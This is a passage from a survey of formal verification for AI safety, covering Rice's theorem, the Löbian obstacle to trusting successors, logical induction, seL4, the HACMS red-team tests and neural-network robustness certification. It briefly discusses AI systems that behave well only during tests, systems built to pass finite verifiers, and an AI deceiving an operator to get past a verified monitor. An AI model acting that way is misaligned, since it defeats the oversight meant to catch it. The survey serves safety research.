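Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a rule Φ that turns each program x into its next version, Φ(x). Φ can be almost any computable procedure, but if two programs compute the same function, their next versions must also compute the same function as each other. A program counts as safe if the function it computes is in a set P, and a program that never answers anything counts as unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita calls Φ disruptive if it turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and if the next version of a program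 that never answers is also unsafe.

He proves that if Φ is disruptive, no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) have the same status, both safe or both unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem, because having the same status as Φ(x) is a non-trivial property of the function that x computes.

He concludes from it that even if people know the current version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next version will be. He also concludes that a system can be permanently certified only once its behaviour has stopped changing, which he takes to mean that it is no longer general.

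Neither conclusion follows. In his own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and Φ keeps the program's answer to the input 0 but makes it run forever on every other input. Every safe program then has an unsafe successor, so people who know that the current version is safe also know that the next one will not be. The undecidable question is whether the current version is safe, and he has assumed that people already know the answer.

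The conclusion about the next version is true for some other rules. Suppose Φ takes the current program's answer to input 0, treats that number as the code of another program, and makes the next version run that program before it answers anything. The next version's safety then depends on whether an arbitrary program halts. A designer who wants a proof can avoid such a rule.

A counterexample disproves the claim about systems that keep changing. Suppose again that a program is safe if it answers every input. Each new version adds one to the previous version's answers, except that if the previous version answers 0 to the input 0, the new version never answers anything. This rule is disruptive, because it turns the safe program that always answers 0 into an unsafe one. But if the first version always answers 1, the second always answers 2, the third always answers 3, and so on. The system never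 stops changing, and a short induction proves that every version is safe.

Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that designers can get around his theorem by limiting the system to a small set of permitted changes, or by requiring it to attach a proof of safety to its actions and wait for a verifier to check each new version. He regards these as sacrifices, because the system must forgo some safe actions when it cannot supply a short enough proof. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has a similar limitation, since it ignores every improvement that it cannot prove.

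He also argues that having one AI supervise another does not help. A supervisor capable of auditing an AGI would have to be an AGI itself, and so would need its own supervisor, without end. This is a serious problem if the supervisor has to work out for itself whether the AI is safe. But if the AI has to supply a proof, the chain of supervisors can end with a proof checker, which does not need to be an AGI.

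Another of his theorems concerns verifiers that test a system only on a finite set of inputs and approve it if nothing goes wrong. Someone can always build a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on others. He thinks every verifier that finishes must have this weakness. But a proof checker does not have it, because it works from the text of the program instead of a sample of its behaviour. His theorem is a good argument for using proofs instead of tests.

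### Programs from strangers

The halting-problem objection holds only for a checker that must verify an arbitrary program it did not help to design. It does not show that proving an advanced AI safe is always impossible.

No algorithm can approve every safe AI program and reject every dangerous one if there is no limit on what companies may submit. A regulator can make the task manageable by requiring each company to supply a proof of safety and rejecting any program that comes without one, although this would also reject some safe programs. Hibbard wanted inspectors of roughly this kind in 2003. With a formal specification, they would not need to understand a design as well as its makers do.

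This works only for someone who can refuse a program. A security team that finds an unknown program already running on its network cannot ask the author for a proof, and the author may have written the program to defeat analysis. The team may still be able to prove something about that program, but no method is guaranteed to succeed. A government that wants to know whether another country's AI is dangerous is in a similar position, and may not even have the code. An AI that accepts programs from strangers has the same problem unless it limits what those programs can do.

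Trained neural networks are hard to verify because their developers only partly design them. The developers choose the architecture and the training method, but training sets the numerical weights that determine the network's behaviour, usually without producing any reason for that behaviour that a proof checker could use. The main obstacle is that there are far too many inputs to try and no invariant that makes trying them unnecessary. Undecidability matters less here, since each pass halts and the input has a limited size. Melo and colleagues recommend building guarantees into the architecture before training, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary finished model is aligned. The number of inputs is another reason to do this, even for networks that always halt.

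## Löb's theorem and the problem of trusting a successor

People could require an AI to prove each successor safe before switching it on, and neither the halting problem nor Rice's theorem rules this out. Löb's theorem is a more serious problem, because it limits what a single well-designed program can prove about a program like itself. In 2004 Yudkowsky called preserving an invariant through self-modification relatively straightforward in theory. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) explained why the most direct way of doing this fails, and called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They studied "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

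### An agent that cannot approve its own copy

Consider an agent that has a goal G, such as preventing a certain disaster, and a formal theory T in which it proves things. Write b → G for the statement that if the agent does b, it achieves G. The agent follows one rule:

> Do b only if T ⊢ (b → G).

Suppose the agent considers building a successor with the same goal, theory and rule, but faster hardware. Building the successor is itself an action, so the agent needs a proof that it achieves G. The natural argument is:

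1. The successor will do b only if it has found a proof in T of b → G.
2. So for anything the successor does, T proves that it achieves G. In symbols, □(b → G).
3. Whatever T proves is true.
4. So anything the successor does achieves G.

The agent can prove step 1 by examining the successor's code, but it cannot carry out step 3, which requires T to prove □(b → G) → (b → G) for every action b. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a given action only if T already proves b → G. If T proved it for all actions, T would also prove that every action achieves the goal, and the rule would permit any action.

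The agent can still approve a successor if it has checked every action the successor might take, but then the successor is of little use. A person who could predict every move of a better chess player would already play as well. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents to satisfy what they called the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do.

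The obstacle arises even when the successor is no smarter than the agent. The agent cannot approve an exact copy of itself, or prove that it will achieve G if it keeps running. Its designers reason outside T, so if they believe that T's theorems are true, they can use step 3 and conclude that the agent is safe. The agent cannot repeat their argument within T.

Agents that never write formal proofs can run into the same problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. In a logic of knowledge, □A means that the agent knows A, and one axiom is □A → A, because nobody can know something false. Once the agent can form sentences about its own knowledge, like the sentence S in the proof of Löb's theorem, the theorem applies and the agent "knows" everything,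 including contradictions. Logics of belief often assume only the special case □⊥ → ⊥, which means that the agent never believes a contradiction, but this is enough to make the logic inconsistent. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this problem.

### Trust that runs out

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus every statement of the form "if T₀ proves A, then A". T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₁ can carry out step 3 for a successor that uses T₀, because the principle required for that step is an axiom of T₁.

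An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can therefore build one with T₉₉, which can build one with T₉₈. After a hundred generations the AI uses T₀ and cannot approve any successor. Designers who expected a billion generations could start with a theory a billion steps up, but each version would still be able to prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described an endless descending sequence of theories, in which an agent using any one theory can trust a successor that uses the next, but the theories still get weaker.

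Another of their constructions, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. In a simplified version, T has a symbol k that stands for a whole number, and T leaves its value open. The agent acts only if T proves that the action avoids disaster for the next k steps. Instead of step 3, T has a weaker principle, where A(k) is any statement about k:

> If k > 0 and T proves A(k), then A(k − 1).

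Suppose the successor takes over after one step. It will act only if it has proved that its action is safe for k steps. By the weaker principle, the agent can conclude that the action is safe for k − 1 steps. If the agent has also checked the step before the handover, it has proved safety for k steps, as required. If k is 0, the agent has nothing to prove. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way.

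Löb's theorem does not interfere, because T never proves that k is greater than 0. T's axioms, including the principle, are also true for every k, by induction. The principle holds trivially when k is 0. If the axioms are true when k is 5, then everything T proves about k is true of 5, so the principle is true when k is 6. The chain of agents therefore avoids disaster for any finite number of steps.

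This works for goals such as avoiding a disaster, where any failure happens at a definite time. It works less well for goals such as eventually curing a disease, because an AI could put that off forever without failing by any particular date. The constructions also assume that the environment is deterministic. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended them to environments the agent only partly knows, but described their extension to probabilities as "very crude". New evidence can overturn a probable conclusion but not a valid proof. They also had no good rule for an agent with too little computing power to find the best possible action. A rule that accepts any good enough action is too permissive.

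The logician Nik Weaver tried another way round the obstacle in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). He used a predicate for what an agent may legitimately assert, alongside the usual one for what it can prove. This approach had more difficulty with self-modification than with judging a single action, because the agent has to endorse in advance every judgement its successor might make. One remedy he considered was to let the successor think but not act. For a self-modifying program, this could mean barring it from changing certain parts of its code.

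### Probabilities instead of proofs

Perhaps an agent only needs to think its successor's conclusions are likely, without proving that they are true. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in April 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

That year Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz circulated a draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, about a system that assigns a probability P(A) to every sentence A, including sentences about P. They proved that such a system can be consistent and also obey this principle:

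> If a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

The system is therefore certain of its own probabilities to any finite precision, but may be wrong about their exact values. One example is the sentence L, defined as "P(L) is less than 1". If P(L) were less than 1, the system would be certain of that, and so certain of L, which would make P(L) equal to 1. So P(L) must be 1, and the system is certain of L even though L is false. But the error is smaller than any positive number, because the system is also certain that P(L) is above 0.999, above 0.9999, and so on.

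The draft proved that suitable probabilities exist, but no computer could calculate them. It also did not explain how an agent should use them to decide whether to build a successor. Christiano himself thought MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, had overstated the importance of the result.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described probabilities for logical sentences that a computer can calculate. The algorithm treats each sentence as a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A slow process proves theorems while simulated traders buy and sell shares in sentences it has not yet settled. Each day the algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

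Many results follow from this condition alone. For example, a system that starts from Peano arithmetic comes to trust it, much as people do, without proving it consistent. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the system assigns on day n to the claim that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n increases. But the system never becomes certain that there is no proof of a contradiction of any length.

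The system also comes to trust its own later beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues put the result roughly like this:

> E_now(A | P_later(A) > p) ≳ p

If the system learned that it would later consider A more than 95% likely, it would now consider A at least about 95% likely, even if A had seemed improbable before. This is a probabilistic counterpart of step 3. The system treats its later belief as evidence for A, which Löb's theorem does not rule out.

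The exact theorem allows for paradoxes. Suppose A states that the system will later give A a probability below 0.5. If the system learns that the later probability will be exactly 0.5, it concludes that A is almost certainly false. If it learns only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives A a probability of roughly 0.5.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that the algorithm uses computing power inefficiently, does not make decisions, and has these properties only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. The last limitation matters most for goal stability. The symbol ≳ allows a shortfall that shrinks to zero at an unspecified rate, so the theorem gives no figure for the chance of surviving a billion changes. The theorem also covers only the later beliefs of the same algorithm, whereas a successor may have a new design.

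*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) makes a similar suggestion about heuristic estimators, which estimate quantities from arguments that later arguments can overturn. Such an estimator could raise its estimate of a quantity if it were told that a good argument exists for the quantity being large, even without being given the argument. The paper calls this kind of self-trust plausible and finds no obstruction from Löb's theorem, but does not prove that it works.

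### Steinhardt's objection

In 2013 Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student who had done research on AI and verification, argued online that the Löbian obstacle hardly mattered. He wrote that people predict their own behaviour fairly well despite it, and that he had seen no argument for why AIs should be different. He added that programmers routinely prove facts about programs even though the general problem is undecidable.

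The point about programs is a good answer to the halting-problem objection, but it does not answer the Löbian obstacle. That obstacle blocks one particular proof the agent needs about a successor it has chosen itself, and does not depend on asking for a procedure that works on every program. A researcher who had attended MIRI's workshops made this reply and complained that Steinhardt was treating MIRI's argument as a beginner's mistake about undecidability.

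Steinhardt then proposed, more concretely, that an AI could choose successors that are easy to analyse. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups, work out which groups can lead to which others, and check the resulting diagram. It would reject any change without a proof of safety.

The researcher answered that MIRI's work began with rejecting such changes. Steinhardt trusted this rule because he believed that a change with a proof of safety really is safe, which is step 3. He could use that principle to approve the first AI, but that AI could not use it to approve its successor. The first AI might check its immediate successor in detail, but it could not do the same for the millionth version, because the 999,999th would build it on principles the first could not understand. The first AI would have to reason that every version is safe because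 a safe version built it.

Another participant described an AI that controls a robot arm in a box containing cake ingredients and a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with more than a negligible chance of pressing the button. The AI may rewrite its own code, subject to the same veto. The participant asked whether the module would really stop the AI from replacing a slow sorting routine with a fast one.

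That depends on what the module has to prove. If it must prove that the new program will never press the button, and the new program's safety depends on the module's own proofs, the obstacle applies. The module could not approve the old program by that standard either. If it only has to prove that the new program is no more dangerous than the old one, the change is easy to approve, because both routines return the same sorted list. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine makes this kind of comparison. But comparison is less helpful if the successor will act on proofs that the current version could not find, because the current version then has to trust those proofs in advance. Many of the most valuable improvements would involve such proofs.

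The two sides eventually made their disagreement clearer. The researcher imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes while keeping its values. The researcher thought that if the emulation used careful human reasoning, it would either end up with different values, stop working, or realise that it could not be confident enough and give up most of the changes. The only way the researcher knew to reach enough confidence was formally verified proof. Steinhardt agreed, with some hedges, that he expected some form of reasoning closer to human thinking to avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem and still be safe enough. Logical induction later supported part of this by showing that a system can trust its future beliefs without being blocked by the theorem. It is still unknown whether any such reasoning is reliable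 enough for billions of changes.

Christiano took a position between them. He agreed that people manage to reason about themselves, but thought this made the problem more interesting. Nobody had a formal account of an agent that reasons "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", and he suspected that such an account was possible.

### Proof or a good track record

In October 2013 Steinhardt discussed the subject with MIRI in person. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had called a meeting with Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky begins by explaining that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often agreed that MIRI had a bad strategy, but that he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why.

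Everyone agreed that a general AI would be far harder to make safe than a Mars rover. Amodei posed the main question, which was whether researchers should respond by trying harder to get formal proofs or by moving away from proofs and thinking in statistical terms. Yudkowsky favoured proof and Steinhardt favoured statistics.

MIRI did not think proof would guarantee that an AI was safe. That month Muehlhauser published a post on its blog titled *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. When Yudkowsky announced the tiling paper, he wrote that the aim was not "some chimera of absolute safety-feeling". At the meeting he rejected describing the outside world in first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics. He hoped to prove that the AI would reason well about an uncertain world and that changing its own code would not make its reasoning worse.

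He objected to relying on statistics because the conditions under which people test an AI may not last. If a thousand items drawn from a well-mixed barrel were good, he would trust the next one to be good too. But a superintelligent AI would face situations unlike any in its tests, so its past behaviour would not be a fair sample. He returned to his example of the AI that makes people smile, this time with programmers who have watched it make people happy 10,000 times but do not know its goal.

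Steinhardt and Amodei found this AI implausible. They thought it would need a detailed understanding of what makes people happy in order to make them smile, and that anything so brittle would fail long before it became dangerous. Steinhardt added that the world changes constantly, so a system that could not cope with change would achieve little. Yudkowsky answered that the AI did understand the difference between smiles and happiness, and that its programmers had misunderstood the AI.

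Amodei then suggested that safety and competence might go together, so that many potentially dangerous AIs would fail before they could do much harm. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work to be safe, but argued that it could work without being safe. If an AI believes that things fall upwards, "reality bites back" when its predictions fail, and the healthy parts of the system can detect the error. But if a fault changes a tenth of its goals, its predictions may all still be correct, and the rest of the system may have no way to detect the fault.

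This answers Amodei's argument as long as the AI's goals are separate from its knowledge. The answer is weaker if developers keep testing the AI's behaviour, because they can notice and correct bad choices too, unless the AI behaves well only during tests.

Yudkowsky wanted rigour in the parts of a Friendly AI that choose actions, and above all in those that control self-modification, but he did not want to prove everything. When Amodei asked about a neural-network vision system that a company such as Google might build, Yudkowsky was happy to include one if its learning algorithm was well understood and it only supplied information. He also doubted anyone could add a safe architecture afterwards to a large system built without one. Muehlhauser thought the easiest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms".

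Developers later used learning for much more than vision. In an AI agent built on a language model, the same trained network interprets the situation and chooses what to do, so there is no small decision-making core to verify. In practice, the field chose the statistical side of Amodei's question. This does not show Yudkowsky was wrong about changing conditions, because developers could adopt testing without showing that its results would carry over to a superintelligence.

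### After MIRI's change of direction

After *Logical Induction*, MIRI researchers treated trust in successors as one problem in embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. In 2018 the institute announced that it was putting much of its effort into other research, most of which it kept private, and in late 2020 it reported that this work had largely failed. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. MIRI made this change because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, not because it had found the Löbian obstacle unimportant.

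Abram Demski, who had worked on these problems at MIRI, continued to research tiling. In *Seeking collaborators*, Demski wrote that nobody was funding the project and asked readers to support it through Patreon, a website for small donations.

*Understanding Trust*, from March 2025, drops the requirement of proof. Its agents choose whatever they expect to have the best results, and a design tiles if an agent with that design never prefers to modify its later self. The agents follow updateless decision theory, so they respond to each situation in the way they would have wanted to commit to before knowing they would face it.

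In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy, with a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues assume that results depend only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. Any policy in which the agent rewrites itself then has the same value as one that produces the same behavior without rewriting, so the agent never has a reason to prefer rewriting. They consider this theorem unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions at once, so no earlier version has to trust a later one.

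A more realistic version chooses one response at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again. It earns $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for pressing one of each. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red too, although pressing green both times would earn more. An agent with this weakness could gain by rewriting itself.

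Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if problems like this do not arise and several other assumptions hold. One assumption is that each self-modification changes the response to only one observation and cannot trigger further self-modifications. Another is that the agent can estimate the value of its later best choice as well as if it already knew that choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and concede that this assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. They describe their results as preliminary sketches that are far from giving practical advice.

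A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent's estimate to be wrong by some amount ε. It shows that the proof does not magnify the error, so the agent never prefers a self-modification by more than ε. The agent may still prefer one by less, so the design is not guaranteed to tile.

### Solved for ideal agents, bypassed in practice

When the tiling paper came out, a commenter asked why its model was more likely to be relevant than modelling a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own settings based on which ones win. The commenter thought there were so many possible models that work on any one would probably be wasted. Yudkowsky replied that researchers needed some formal starting point, even one they knew would not work for probabilistic agents, because it would let them state exactly what they could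 not yet do. In the post announcing the paper, he had argued that someone who cannot explain how to play perfect chess even with unlimited computing power has no hope of building a real chess program, though he was not certain that the same held for self-modifying AI.

So far the commenter's doubts look justified. Training a neural network is more like tuning the chess program than searching for proofs, and developers compare the network with its successor on tests rather than asking it to prove that the successor is safe. Löb's theorem has no bearing on that comparison, so the developers of leading AI systems have bypassed the obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions largely solved the problem for agents that prove theorems about a deterministic world. The obstacle may disappear for agents with uncertain beliefs and limited computing power, but nobody has shown that such agents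 would keep their goals through a long series of changes.

The obstacle could matter again if people wanted an AI to certify its successors by proof, and each successor's safety depended on the proofs it would find later. Even then, they might avoid it by keeping part of the system fixed. A reader of Demski's research plan suggested something similar, a learning algorithm with a "fixed meta level" inside which the AI could still become very powerful. For example, people could keep a proof checker that the AI cannot alter and require every new version to come with a proof that it never writes outside its own memory. The proof would be about what the program's instructions do, so no version would have to prove that its own logic is sound. This works for properties that people can state as facts about a program, but "will never cause a disaster" is much harder to state that way.

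## Formal-methods researchers take up AI safety, 2009 to 2022

In October 2009, while Powell and Clark were arguing on SL4 about minds with fixed goals, a group of Australian researchers presented a machine-checked proof that the core of a real operating system, thousands of lines long, does what its specification requires. Their subject was ordinary software, but they gave later AI safety researchers an example the mailing lists had lacked of a useful program that size with such a proof.

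### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described a very small kernel, with 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code. They proved that the C code always behaves as an abstract specification describes.

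The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each request to the kernel does, but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C program is the kernel itself. The team proved that whenever the C program takes a step, the executable specification can take a matching one, and that the abstract specification can in turn match each step of the executable specification. By induction, the C program never does anything that the abstract specification does not allow. As with Euclid's program, most of the work went into invariants. The proof has more than 150, including one that no two kernel objects overlap in memory.

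It follows that the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and that no program running on it can subvert it with a malformed request. The proof's only assumption about those programs is that they can't change memory they don't have access to, so the guarantee would hold even if one of them were an AI that nobody understood.

The work took 25 person-years, according to NICTA (2009), the institute where the team worked. Of these, 12 went into verifying the kernel and 10 into building the formal frameworks. The proof came to 200,000 lines, or roughly 3,500 printed pages according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. Testing had found 16 bugs, and verification found another 460, about 160 in the C code, 150 in the design and 150 in the specification against which the team was checking the program. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) covers later attempts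 to have language models do this kind of work.

Klein and colleagues accepted that a cynic could say they had proved that the program has exactly the same bugs as its specification. They answered that the specification is a third of the size of the code when both are written in the same notation, and that it uses simpler concepts, so it is easier to examine.

They also assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were correct. Later work removed the compiler from this list by proving that the machine code matches the C program. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) reported that they had kept the proof current through almost a decade of changes to the kernel.

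### A drone with attackers on board

DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave seL4 a harder test in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which aimed to build vehicles that remote attackers could not take over. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes one team's work on a small open-source quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. A "red team" of professional penetration testers acted as the attackers. They had the source code, all the design documents and six weeks for each attempt, but no physical access. The programme assumed that the hardware was correct.

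At the start, the red team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They took over the quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a new language that rules out memory errors. They proved that the quadcopter ignores any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that it eventually acts on every proper message that reaches it. The proof does not cover messages that never arrive, so an enemy could still jam the radio. The red team spent another six weeks trying to break into the quadcopter and failed.

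For the next round, the researchers added a second computer running seL4, which kept two partitions apart. One held the verified code for talking to the ground station, and the other held Linux and unverified camera software. This time the red team began inside the Linux partition with full administrator rights. During a flight, they destroyed the camera software but could not break out of the partition or disturb the flying. The helicopter also withstood attack, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

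Failed attacks are only tests, and a better team with another week might have found a flaw. The result is persuasive because, as expected from the proofs, the attackers compromised the unverified part but not the verified ones.

In the last phase, the researchers added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides the rest of the software to keep the vehicle inside a permitted area. It works whether a hacker or a bug causes the trouble, and it can be proved correct without understanding the software it overrides. Later proposals for AI call this kind of component a gatekeeper.

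Fisher and colleagues concluded that engineers should verify only the components that protect the rest, and should write the program and its proof together. HACMS proved a few properties of chosen components and arranged the system to tolerate failures in the others. This was much less ambitious than Yudkowsky's 2005 goal of proving a theorem about every later version of an AI.

Under this approach, an AI could still exploit whatever the verified components allow. For example, the quadcopter obeys anyone with the right credentials, including an operator whom an AI has deceived.

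The assumptions also matter in practice. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source program does. In 2011 a testing tool found 325 bugs in C compilers, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part of the compiler that the proof did not cover and in the description of the hardware. In the verified middle of the compiler, the tool found no errors of the kind it had found in every other compiler it tested.

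### A proof about a small neural network

In 2015 the computer scientist Stuart Russell, with Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, brought the two traditions together in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. It cited seL4 and HACMS alongside MIRI's work on self-modification, and distinguished whether a system meets its specification from whether the specification describes the right system.

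With neural networks, even the first question is awkward. Nobody can write a formula that picks out the images that show a pedestrian, so there is no obvious specification to check. Researchers began with a property they could state. A classifier is locally robust at an input if it gives the same label to every input close enough to it. For an input p with label t and a tolerance ε, this means:

> If |xᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then the network gives x the label t.

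In a photograph, the xᵢ are the colour values of the pixels. Consider a much smaller network with two inputs:

```
h₁ = x₁ + x₂
h₂ = x₁ − x₂
r₁ = max(0, h₁)
r₂ = max(0, h₂)
y  = r₁ − 2·r₂ + 0.5
```

The function max(0, h), known as a ReLU, appears throughout modern networks. Suppose that the label is A if y is positive and B otherwise. The input (1, 1) gives h₁ = 2, h₂ = 0 and y = 2.5, so its label is A. To find out whether the label stays the same for ε = 0.25, one can carry a range of possible values through the network, a method called bound propagation:

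1. Each input lies between 0.75 and 1.25.
2. So h₁ lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and h₂ between −0.5 and 0.5.
3. So r₁ is at least 1.5, and r₂ is at most 0.5.
4. So y is at least 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 + 0.5, which is 1.

The label is A for every input in the region. For ε = 0.5, the same steps show only that y is at least −0.5, which does not establish the label. This bound is too low because the calculation combines the smallest h₁, which requires both inputs to be 0.5, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ to be 1.5.

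Better methods keep track of how the values depend on the inputs. Here h₁ is always positive, so r₁ = h₁. As h₂ runs from −1 to 1, r₂ never rises above the straight line (h₂ + 1)/2. Substituting both gives

> y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.5 ≥ 0.5

so the network is robust for ε = 0.5 after all. For ε = 0.75 it is not, since the input (1.75, 0.25) gives y = −0.5.

In larger networks even these bounds are often too loose, and the tool returns "unknown". It can then split the problem into two cases, one where h₂ is positive and one where it isn't. Once every ReLU has a known sign, the network is a linear formula, which standard methods can handle. But each uncertain ReLU can double the number of cases.

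In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues described a way to put off most of these splits. They applied it to ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, cases. Some of the properties they checked were much closer to a real safety requirement than local robustness is. One concerned the network's score for "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is far away and much slower. Verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

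### How far verification had got by 2026

The ACAS Xu problems are now easy to solve. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, within a time limit of under two minutes per combination. The property held in 139 combinations and failed in 47.

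The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool proved all 18 properties set for that network. Some of these allowed a single pixel to change, and others allowed all 150,528 colour values to change slightly. Each property covers only specified changes to one image, so the proofs provide no guarantee for other images.

The better kind of bound propagation is becoming feasible for networks with more neurons. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) ran it to completion on a version of VGG-16 with 13.6 million neurons, which none of the earlier tools they compared had managed. A completed calculation may still fail to prove the property because the bounds are too loose.

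Another approach is to design the network so that its robustness is easy to prove. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built image classifiers with one to two billion parameters from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. Close inputs therefore produce close outputs, so if the top label scores far enough above the others, robustness can be proved with almost no further work.

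Researchers measure success by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and would provably still label correctly after any allowed change. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small images, and ImageNet is a larger, harder collection.

| Images | Allowed change | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 in every colour value | 83.5% | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
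| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in every colour value | 57.2% | 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 in every colour value | 41.2% | 27.8% | Ladner and colleagues |
| ImageNet | total distance of 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | total distance of 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

A total distance of 36/255 is so small that changing a single colour value by a seventh of its range uses it up. More training data helps only slowly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) cites a CIFAR-10 measurement in which doubling the data added about 5% to certified accuracy.

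Most of these results also fall short of what seL4 offered, because no proof checker confirms them and the user has to trust a large, complicated tool. The organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. Second-placed Vibecheck had none, although its developers had produced it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Many of the methods also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to supply a proof that others can check.

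Language models are even harder to verify, and only partly because of their size. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) points out that text has no natural equivalent of a slightly different image. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase may have no words in common with the original. One set of problems in the competition instead turns the paraphrases of a sentence into points in a 30-dimensional space and draws the smallest box around them. The network, which screens questions to a chatbot, must give every point in the box the same label. The two best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

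Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The changes they allowed to the numbers representing each word were only about 3% to 7% as large as the smallest change from swapping one word or word fragment for another. Their results for the whole model also depend on an error estimate from samples, with a safety margin, so they are weaker than a full proof. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), most defences developers use with language models have no provable guarantees.

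### Verified AI

Local robustness became popular because people could define it, not because anyone thought it was what safety consists of. Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, of the University of California, Berkeley, asked what a more meaningful guarantee would require. They wrote *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* in 2016 and published a revised version in Communications of the ACM in 2022. They started from the usual form of a verification problem:

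> S ∥ E ⊨ Φ

Here S is a model of the system, E is a model of its environment and Φ is the specification. The formula means that S, running in E, satisfies Φ. The environment was simple to describe for seL4, because the proof allowed the programs running on the kernel to do anything. But a proof that a self-driving car is safe has to assume something about other drivers, because no car is safe if they can do anything.

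The first of the paper's five challenges is modeling the environment. Designers may not know what kinds of objects a car will meet, let alone how they will behave. Seshia and his colleagues proposed learning probabilistic models of the environment from data and having the system monitor whether the assumptions behind its proof still hold. If they don't, the system can switch to a simpler and safer mode.

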